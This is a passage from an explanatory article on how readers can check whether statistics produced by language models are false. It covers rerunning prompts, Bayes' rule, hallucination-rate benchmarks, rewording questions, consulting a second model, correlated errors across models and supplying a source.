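The margin is widest when μ is 0.5, at about 31 percentage points with 10 samples and 10 points with 100. Halving the latter to 5 points would take about 384 samples. Yang and colleagues chose 100. When they drew smaller sets from 200 samples per question, their comparisons between methods were mostly stable by 100 samples, and often with fewer.

The same formula applies to a recurrence rate, but it fails near 0 and 1. If 20 out of 20 reruns match, the formula gives a margin of zero, although the exact calculation allows a disagreement rate of up to 14 percent. Yang and colleagues warn about this and mention Wilson intervals, a standard alternative that works better at the extremes.

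A reader rarely needs 100 samples. Yang and colleagues were measuring models, but someone checking a figure mainly wants to know whether the same number comes back nearly always or only seldom.

Darshan and colleagues tested how reliable three samples are, using 150 questions and LLaDA, one of their diffusion models. For each question, they measured the share of answers in the largest matching group, with 18 answers and with three. A single draw of three was off by about 0.14 on average. The average over many draws of three was off by about 0.009, but a reader who reruns a prompt twice has just one draw.

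They also sorted the wrong answers into repeated and varying errors, counting an error as repeated if more than half of the answers matched. Three answers gave the same label as 18 for about 79 percent of the errors. That rate could differ for another model, or for a reader who requires all three answers to match.

### What a pass is worth

A precise recurrence rate still doesn't tell the reader how likely a figure is to be false. That also depends on how many figures are false to begin with, and on how often true and false ones recur. Bayes' rule combines the three:

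P(false, given stable) = f × s / (f × s + (1 − f) × t)

Here f is the share of figures that are false, s is the share of false figures that recur, and t is the share of true figures that recur. Suppose a report has 100 figures, 40 of them are false, and 90 percent of the true ones recur. The next table compares two values of s.

| Result of the check | If 60% of false figures recur | If 10% of false figures recur |
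|---|---|---|
| Stable | 24 of 78 are false (31%) | 4 of 58 are false (7%) |
| Unstable | 16 of 22 are false (73%) | 36 of 42 are false (86%) |

Before the check, any figure had a 40 percent chance of being false. A pass lowers that chance to only 31 percent if 60 percent of false figures recur, but to 7 percent if 10 percent recur. A failure raises it to 73 percent in the first case and 86 percent in the second, a smaller difference. The value of a pass therefore depends mainly on the share of errors that repeat. In Darshan and colleagues' tests, that share ranged from 7 to 77 percent, depending on the model, the questions and the matching rule.

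More samples don't solve this problem if some errors repeat every time. Suppose again that 40 percent of figures are false, and that the model repeats half of the false ones in every run and gives each of the others in 20 percent of runs. It gives each true figure in 95 percent of runs.

| Rule | True figures that pass | False figures that pass | Chance that a stable figure is false | Chance that an unstable figure is false |
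|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rerun matches | 95% | 60% | 30% | 84% |
| Both of 2 match | 90% | 52% | 28% | 77% |
| All 10 match | 60% | 50% | 36% | 45% |
| At least 7 of 10 match | 99.9% | 50% | 25% | Over 99% |

Requiring ten matches out of ten makes a pass weaker evidence than a match on a single rerun, because the rule rejects many true figures and none of the errors that always repeat. The last rule does about as well as any number of reruns could. It passes nearly every true figure and rejects nearly every error that varies, yet a quarter of the figures it passes are still false. Under that rule, going from one rerun to ten raises the chance that a passing figure is true by only 5 percentage points, but it makes a failure nearly conclusive evidence that the figure is false.

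That near certainty comes from assuming that the model gives every true figure 95 percent of the time. Some true figures would also fail the check, such as a population figure that changes with the definition of the city, or a fact that the model recalls in only half of its runs. The chance that an unstable figure is false would then be lower.

### How often a model guesses

The share of figures that are false before any check, known as the base rate, differs between models. One reason is that some models answer when they don't know, while others decline. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual knowledge from a company that compares AI models. It reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of a model's responses other than correct ones that are wrong answers:

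wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest rates, at 4 percent. The very small LFM3-1.7B came next at 8 percent, which suggests that a low rate depends more on declining to answer than on having broad knowledge.

A hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the responses that were not correct, including refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79 percent of the questions correctly at maximum effort, the most of any model, and had a net score of 67. Right answers raise the net score, wrong ones lower it and refusals don't affect it. The score runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so it appears to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If so, about 12 percent of the model's responses were wrong (79 − 67). Its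 hallucination rate would then be about 57 percent (12 / 21), far above the 4 percent for the two Gemini models. But only about 13 percent of the answers it gave would be wrong, if none of its other responses were partly right.

Older results show that a model can have a lower hallucination rate than another and still get a larger share of its answers wrong. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-4o declined only 1 percent of them, while Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, declined 75 percent. By the definition above, their hallucination rates would be about 98 and 21 percent. Yet 79 percent of the answers Claude 3 Haiku gave were wrong, compared with 61 percent for GPT-4o.

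The table applies Bayes' rule to three base rates, again assuming that 90 percent of true answers and 60 percent of false ones recur. The first model is hypothetical, answering 70 percent of questions correctly with a hallucination rate of 4 percent.

| Model | Given answers that are false | Chance that a stable answer is false | Chance that an unstable answer is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical model that seldom guesses | 1.7% | 1% | 6% |
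| Claude Fable 5.2 on AA-Omniscience | 13% | 9% | 38% |
| GPT-4o on SimpleQA | 61% | 51% | 86% |

The check performs equally well in all three rows, but an unstable answer is probably right in the first two and probably wrong in the third. With GPT-4o, even a stable answer is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

How far a repeated answer can be trusted depends as much on the subject as on the model. In tests by Darshan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B got 29 percent of questions wrong on TriviaQA and 71 percent on HotpotQA. Its errors repeated at similar rates on both sets, 66 and 63 percent under the looser matching rule. If 90 percent of right answers also repeated, a repeated answer would be wrong 23 percent of the time on TriviaQA and 63 percent on HotpotQA.

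None of these rates applies directly to a report on small firms. Test questions are often harder than the facts in a typical report, but a model can decline a test question more easily than it can leave the numbers out of a report that calls for them. In Lucic's check of statistics credited to named organizations, 21 of 23 were wrong. If that were the base rate, a stable statistic would still be false 87.5 percent of the time under the same assumptions.

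### Answer frequency and accuracy

Bayes' rule requires three numbers that a reader seldom has. A simpler approach is to treat the share of runs that give an answer as the chance that the answer is right. This works if the model is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives in 70 percent of runs are right about 70 percent of the time.

Wei and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, which is relevant here because about 33 percent of its answers are dates and 15 percent are other numbers. They asked each of four OpenAI models every question 100 times at temperature 1, took the most common answer and compared its frequency with its accuracy. For all the models, more frequent answers were more often right. For o1-preview, the best calibrated, frequency and accuracy were roughly equal. GPT-4o was better calibrated than the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

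The result gives some support to resampling, because an answer's frequency was informative across a wide range, not only when all the answers agreed. But Wei and colleagues grouped answers by exact text, so different wordings of one answer could make it look less frequent than it was. They also kept only questions that earlier OpenAI models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. And they scored only the most common answer, while the figure in a reader's report may be one the model gives in 10 of 100 runs.

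The relationship between agreement and accuracy also varies between tests. On Ding's multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1's answers with at least 80 percent agreement were wrong 48 percent of the time, so a reader who took 80 percent agreement to mean an 80 percent chance of being right would have been badly overconfident.

Frequency also depends on temperature, but accuracy largely doesn't. Yang and colleagues ran three open models at their recommended temperatures, then at half and a quarter of those. Average accuracy on trivia, school mathematics and general exam questions changed by at most 1.2 percentage points. Lowering the temperature generally makes a model's most common answer more frequent, so in these cases it would have raised agreement without making the answers noticeably more accurate. If frequency matches accuracy at temperature 1, it may therefore not match at 0.25.

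### A proof that repetition reduces errors

A mathematical result from January 2026 appears to promise much more from repetition. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, consider a fixed prompt that the model answers correctly with probability p in each run. If the runs are independent, the chance that all N of them are wrong is

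(1 − p)ᴺ

which falls exponentially as N grows. In one of their tests, a small Qwen3 model had to return the seventh word of a sentence and succeeded in 33 percent of runs. The chance that ten runs would all fail is 0.67¹⁰, or about 1.8 percent.

The formula gives the chance that a right answer appears somewhere among the runs. It doesn't identify that answer, and Rautenberg and Schippkus point out that picking one of the answers at random is no better than running the prompt once. They therefore add a judge, a language model that accepts or rejects each answer. Suppose the judge accepts 75 percent of right answers and 25 percent of wrong ones. In the seventh-word task, about 40 percent of the accepted answers would still be wrong:

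0.67 × 0.25 / (0.67 × 0.25 + 0.33 × 0.75) ≈ 0.40

If 17 more judges of the same quality then voted on each accepted answer, the share would fall to about 0.8 percent.

Experiments on three word-extraction tasks matched the formulas closely, but the judges were simulated. A program reversed the correct verdict at random a quarter of the time, so the judges' mistakes were independent by design. A real model may accept a plausible fabricated figure, such as "43 percent of firms", in every vote, and then 17 votes are no more reliable than one.

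The proof also assumes that the runs of the original prompt are independent and come from the same distribution. Fresh conversations usually satisfy this for a single prompt, as long as no saved replies, memory features or reused seeds link the runs. But independent runs can all repeat an error that the model learned in training. To address this, the proof requires p to be above zero, but nobody can verify that when the figure's true value is unknown. If p is 0.001, there is a 99 percent chance that ten runs will all be wrong, and it would take about 3,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the right answer at least once.

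Putting a model's average accuracy into the formula would also be a mistake, because accuracy can vary from question to question. Suppose two models each answer 33 percent of 100 questions correctly on average. The first has a 33 percent chance on every question, so in ten runs it will get about two of them wrong every time. The second always gets the same 33 questions right and the other 67 wrong, however many times it is run. Real models fall somewhere in between. Yang and colleagues found that on trivia questions Olmo 3 7B had got wrong in a single run, its accuracy per question over repeated runs ranged from 0 to 1.

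Eventually producing the right answer means little when the percentages are invented. A program that picks a whole number from 1 to 100 at random meets all the conditions of the proof. If the true share of firms without a plan is 22 percent, the program has a 95 percent chance of producing 22 at least once in 299 runs, but it will probably also produce nearly every other percentage.

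## Changing the wording, the model or the source

Every rerun of a prompt uses the same wording, model and attached documents. If one of these leads to a wrong figure, it will probably do so again. A reader can test for this by rewording the question, putting it to another model or supplying a source.

### Rewording the question

When a prompt is reworded, a model's overall accuracy can stay the same while many of its answers change. Suppose a model gets 35 of 100 questions right with one version of a prompt and 35 with another. If it gets no question right with both versions, at least 70 answers have changed. Ganesh and colleagues use the term "prompt multiplicity" for cases where versions of a prompt with similar accuracy lead to different answers to individual questions. They measure it by "ambiguity", the share of questions whose answer differs between at least two versions.

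They tested 16 open models on eight benchmarks. The table shows results on two of those benchmarks for the largest model from each of six families. Med-HALT consists of medical questions, and the prompt versions listed the answer options in different orders. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and the prompt versions differed in the order of the worked examples at the start.

| Model | Accuracy on Med-HALT | Answers that changed, Med-HALT | Answers that changed, TruthfulQA |
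|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 29.0% | 52% | 23% |
| Pythia 12B | 28.2% | 50% | 20% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 28.5% | 56% | 18% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 34.8% | 61% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 34.6% | 31% | 17% |
| OPT 30B | 28.3% | 50% | 23% |

Accuracy on Med-HALT had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points across versions, yet five of the six models changed at least half of their answers. The software always chose the option with the highest probability, adjusted for length, rather than sampling at random, so repeating any one version would have revealed almost none of this variation.

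These rates don't apply directly to written figures, because all the questions were multiple choice and, on most benchmarks, the researchers changed the layout rather than the words. Ambiguity also rises with the number of versions tried, since one different answer is enough to count.

Ganesh and colleagues then tested whether four common detectors, including an adaptation of SelfCheckGPT, respond to wrong answers or to inconsistent ones. For each model, they compared a detector's average scores for right and wrong answers, and then for consistent and inconsistent ones. Scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of 12 combinations of detector and benchmark, but between right and wrong answers in only 6, none of them on TruthfulQA.

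They conclude that the detectors measure consistency rather than correctness. This is a little too strong, since half of the combinations did separate right answers from wrong ones. But the conclusion fits TruthfulQA well, because models tend to repeat popular misconceptions there.

If a model looks up documents before answering, rewording the prompt can also change which documents it finds. When the researchers added a Wikipedia search, more answers became consistently right, but different wordings often retrieved different documents, and some answers changed as a result.

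#### Equivalent questions and opposite questions

Sometimes a new wording corrects an answer that resampling leaves unchanged. In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe a model that answered no in all three runs to the question "Is 3691 a prime number?", although 3691 is prime. It answered yes when asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one. In two of the three original runs it gave 7 and 13 as factors, and in the other it gave 7 and 19, so a reader who compared the factors as well as the verdicts would have had a warning without rewording the question.

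SAC3 has a model write several equivalent questions, then puts them to both the original model and a second one. A language model judges whether each question and its answer together mean the same as the original pair. It compares pairs rather than answers alone because "yes" to one question can mean the same as "no" to another. The suspicion score combines the shares of pairs that don't match.

On two sets of open questions, SAC3 had AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.77, which were 0.14 and 0.07 higher than those from rerunning the original question. On two sets of yes-or-no questions, its AUROCs were 0.99 and 0.97. But one of these sets was about prime numbers, and every number in it was prime, so a program that flagged every "no" as wrong would have scored a perfect 1.

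Rewording may also make the share of matching answers a more realistic measure of confidence. According to *Just rephrase it!* (2024), rewording makes the distribution of answers flatter than resampling does, much as a higher temperature would.

With percentages, a reader can also ask the opposite question. If 43 percent of firms have no plan for a cyberattack, 57 percent have one. A model that answers 43 percent to both questions must be wrong at least once. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use contradictions like this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to find errors without knowing the right answers. For example, they pair the statement that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two with the statement that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, but a model that accepts only the false statement doesn't contradict itself, so the method misses the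 error.

Asking opposite questions should work well for detecting default numbers, because a model that tends to write 43 may do so whichever way the question is put. But Gorbett and colleagues tested this on true-or-false claims, not on invented percentages.

### Asking another model

A second model often doesn't share the first one's repeated errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample. The overlap is small partly because Llama, the larger model, probably answered more of the questions correctly, and partly because an error counted only if it recurred in every sample from both models. A single answer from the second model would match the first model's error somewhat more often.

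The researchers used this to improve their classifier, which predicts errors from a model's internal state. They had a second model read the first one's answer, trained a classifier on the second model's internal state, and combined the two scores:

score = (1 − λ) × (score from first model) + λ × (score from second model)

They chose λ, a weight between 0 and 1, by testing values on separate questions. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88 when they came from different datasets.

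Much of the gain seems to come from using a more capable second model. On science questions that Qwen2.5 7B had answered, the original classifier scored 0.825. Adding a second model raised the score to 0.845 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and to 0.879 with a 70-billion-parameter one. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the best weight was λ = 1, which leaves out the first model's internal state.

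Chat users can't see a model's internal states, but they can compare answers from different models. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared taking ten samples from one model with taking two from each of five models of similar size. Sampling from five models predicted errors better. Disagreement between models was most informative when a single model's samples agreed, which is where resampling that model fails. Checking for this disagreement helped most on tasks with one correct answer, such as a request for a specific statistic.

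Developers with access to a second model's token probabilities can use them to score the first model's answer without generating another. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measures how improbable the first model's answer is according to the second. In the paper's example, Llama 3 8B gives 1942 instead of 1941 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5 7B assigns that answer a low probability. The score is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a one-token answer with a probability of 0.02 scores 50. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the score predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty.

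A second model can expose an error even when its own answers are wrong. Darshan and colleagues asked two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, the same 600 questions. Both models got 347 of them wrong, but on 57 percent of those, one model repeated the same wrong answer while the other's answers varied. When asked for Charles Dickens's final, unfinished novel (*The Mystery of Edwin Drood*), LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong answers, including *Bleak House*.

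LLaDA repeated its error on 275 questions. Dream's three answers included the right one for only 10 percent of these. They were wrong but varied for 66 percent, and agreed on a wrong answer, though not necessarily LLaDA's, for the other 24 percent. Checking with Dream would therefore often have cast doubt on LLaDA's repeated errors but would seldom have corrected them. It would have cast doubt so often partly because Dream's wrong answers vary unusually often, so a different second model might have exposed fewer errors.

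### When different models make the same mistake

Other studies find far more overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 42 percent on the second. Random choices would have matched 33 percent of the time on the first and 13 percent on the second.

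Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87 percent of the questions both missed, although neither company had announced any connection. Answers from two products with different names may therefore not be independent.

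Later results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent. In a small check by Ding, GPT-4.1 and three Claude models shared wrong answers about twice as often as expected from their general tendencies to choose certain options, though the result for Claude Opus 4.7 could have been due to chance.

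These results are compatible with the 9.6 percent in *Too Consistent to Detect*. The high rates cover only questions that both models missed, while the 9.6 percent also includes questions that the second model got right. Multiple-choice questions also offer only a few wrong answers. Two models asked for a percentage are less likely to give the same wrong one unless something leads both to it.

Models can give the same figure because they share a convention. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a chemistry problem for which all four models gave an enthalpy of 1,900 kJ/mol. The expected answer was 11.44 kJ/g, the same quantity per gram instead of per mole. Models may also have similar ideas of what sounds plausible. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), one model wrote multiple-choice questions about concepts that don't exist, and other models often chose the answer it had marked as correct.

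Adding more models doesn't remove the problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. A calculation based on how often pairs of models fail together predicted that they would all miss only 2.3 percent. The models didn't necessarily give the same wrong answers, so some of these errors could still show up as disagreement.

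#### A different company or a better model

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 25 percent and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim about 6 percent of the time. In one set of tests on 15 open models, the average correlation was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families. Those correlations would raise the 6 percent to 13 and 11 percent, respectively. If one model were replaced with another that accepts only 10 percent of false claims, the figure would fall to 7 percent, even at the higher correlation.

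In the tests, mixing model families lowered the shared rate from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one method of reading the models' internal states, but raised it from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another. A second model's accuracy on the subject therefore matters more than which company made it.

In the earlier example, 80 figures pass a check of ten reruns, 60 of them true and 20 false. Suppose a second model then agrees with 85 percent of the true figures. If it also repeats 10 percent of the false ones, 53 figures pass both checks and 2 of them, about 4 percent, are false. If it repeats 60 percent of the false ones, 63 figures pass and 12 of them, or 19 percent, are false.

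Whether a second model repeats a wrong figure probably depends on why the first model was wrong. Models differ in which random numbers they produce most often, so a second model should often expose a figure that was just the first model's default. It is less likely to expose a misprint that many websites have copied, because models from different companies probably learned from much of the same text.

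### Putting a source in the prompt

Supplying a source gives the model real numbers to copy. In *How to Stop AI from Making Up Numbers*, Lucic recommends pasting trusted data above the request and adding the instruction "Use only numbers from the source material above." If the source has no relevant number, the model should make its point without one.

Clarethium compared this with an instruction to label anything that goes beyond the source. A script then searched the source for every number in the reports. Each rate in the table comes from six reports on three topics.

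| Instruction | Numbers missing from the source, Grok 4.1 Fast | Numbers missing from the source, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Label whatever goes beyond the source | 7.71% | 6.07% |
| Use only numbers from the source | 1.59% | 1.66% |

Lucic describes the stricter instruction as five times better. On Grok, it also raised the count of sourced numbers from 419 to 620. Together with the rates, these counts imply that the model wrote about 35 unsourced numbers under the first instruction and 10 under the second, a 3.5-fold drop. The rest of the improvement comes from dividing by a larger total.

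The script is also a rough test. Lucic expects most of the numbers it flags to be legitimate calculations from the source. The script also does not flag a real number attached to the wrong claim.

Lucic's article begins with the finding that 77 to 100 percent of numbers change between runs, and then presents the 1.6 percent as the result of the fix. These rates measure different things. The first counts percentages that failed to recur, and the second counts numbers missing from a document. The experiment described earlier, with nine reports written from a source and nine without one, applied both measures to the same reports:

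| | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers missing from the source | 55% | 9% |
| Numbers that changed between versions | 75% | 38% |

On a like-for-like comparison, providing the source therefore cut instability by about half. If both measures cover the same numbers, at least 29 percent of the numbers in the reports with a source appeared in that source but did not recur, probably because the model included different statistics each time.

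#### Why a copied error is stable

If a pasted report contains the trade body's misprinted 21 percent, nearly every run that uses the statistic will repeat 21, as it would any other number in the prompt. Rewording the question or giving the same report to another model won't change this. Users should therefore leave the report out when they test other wordings and other models.

A misreading can be just as stable across runs. Suppose a table with unclear headings lists the share of firms with a plan beside the share without one. A model that reads the wrong column in one run is likely to read it again in the next, because the headings are still unclear.

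The same can happen with material a model learned in training. In *GT-FENG*, Feng (2026) asked nine models the same 153 questions twice, about particular states' income limits for Medicaid, the US health insurance program for people on low incomes. Across the nine models, 981 answers were wrong in the same way both times, and 58.6 percent of those matched another state's limit.

For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave Oklahoma's limit for parents as 41 percent of the federal poverty level. That is Iowa's limit, but it was also Oklahoma's in 2018. A reader can't tell from the number alone which limit the model used, if either. After Feng added more of each state's own records, including old limits, the share of wrong answers that matched only other states fell to 33.1 percent.

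Letting the model search for the source doesn't necessarily help. Feng refers to a benchmark on French tax law in which search systems cited the current version of a law when a different version applied.

### One figure through all the checks

Suppose a model writes in a report that "43 percent of firms" have no plan for a cyberattack, and a reader wants to apply this figure to small British firms in 2024. The results below are hypothetical.

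| Check | Result | What it makes unlikely | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask ten times, in fresh conversations without search, what share of British firms with fewer than 50 employees had no plan in 2024 | 43 percent in nine runs | The number came from a chance draw | It could be a default, an effect of the wording or a learned error |
| Reword the question, then ask what share did have a plan | 43 and 57 percent | One phrasing produced the number, or the model writes 43 by default | The model could have learned a wrong value |
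| Ask a stronger model from another company, again without search | 43 percent in four of five runs | The error is peculiar to the first model | Both models could have learned the same wrong value |
| Find the survey that the models name, paste it into the prompt and ask again | 61 percent in every run | The survey supports 43 percent for small firms | The model could be misreading the survey |
| Read the survey's table | 61 percent for small firms, 43 percent for firms with 50 to 249 employees | The model misread the table | The survey itself could be wrong or unrepresentative |

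The 43 percent figure was real but attached to the wrong group of firms. It passed the first three checks because it was stable, even though it was false. Both models had presumably learned it from the same survey or from articles about it.

Scattered answers to the first question would have been reason enough to drop the figure or look it up. Contradictory answers to the second question would have proved that at least one was false. If the second model had given 61 percent, the reader would have had two figures to look up but no proof of which was right.

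The order of the checks can also change. If the report names a survey that is easy to find, the reader should start with the survey's table, because that may take only a few minutes and makes the other checks unnecessary. The first three checks are more useful when a report has dozens of figures without sources and the reader has to decide which to look up first.
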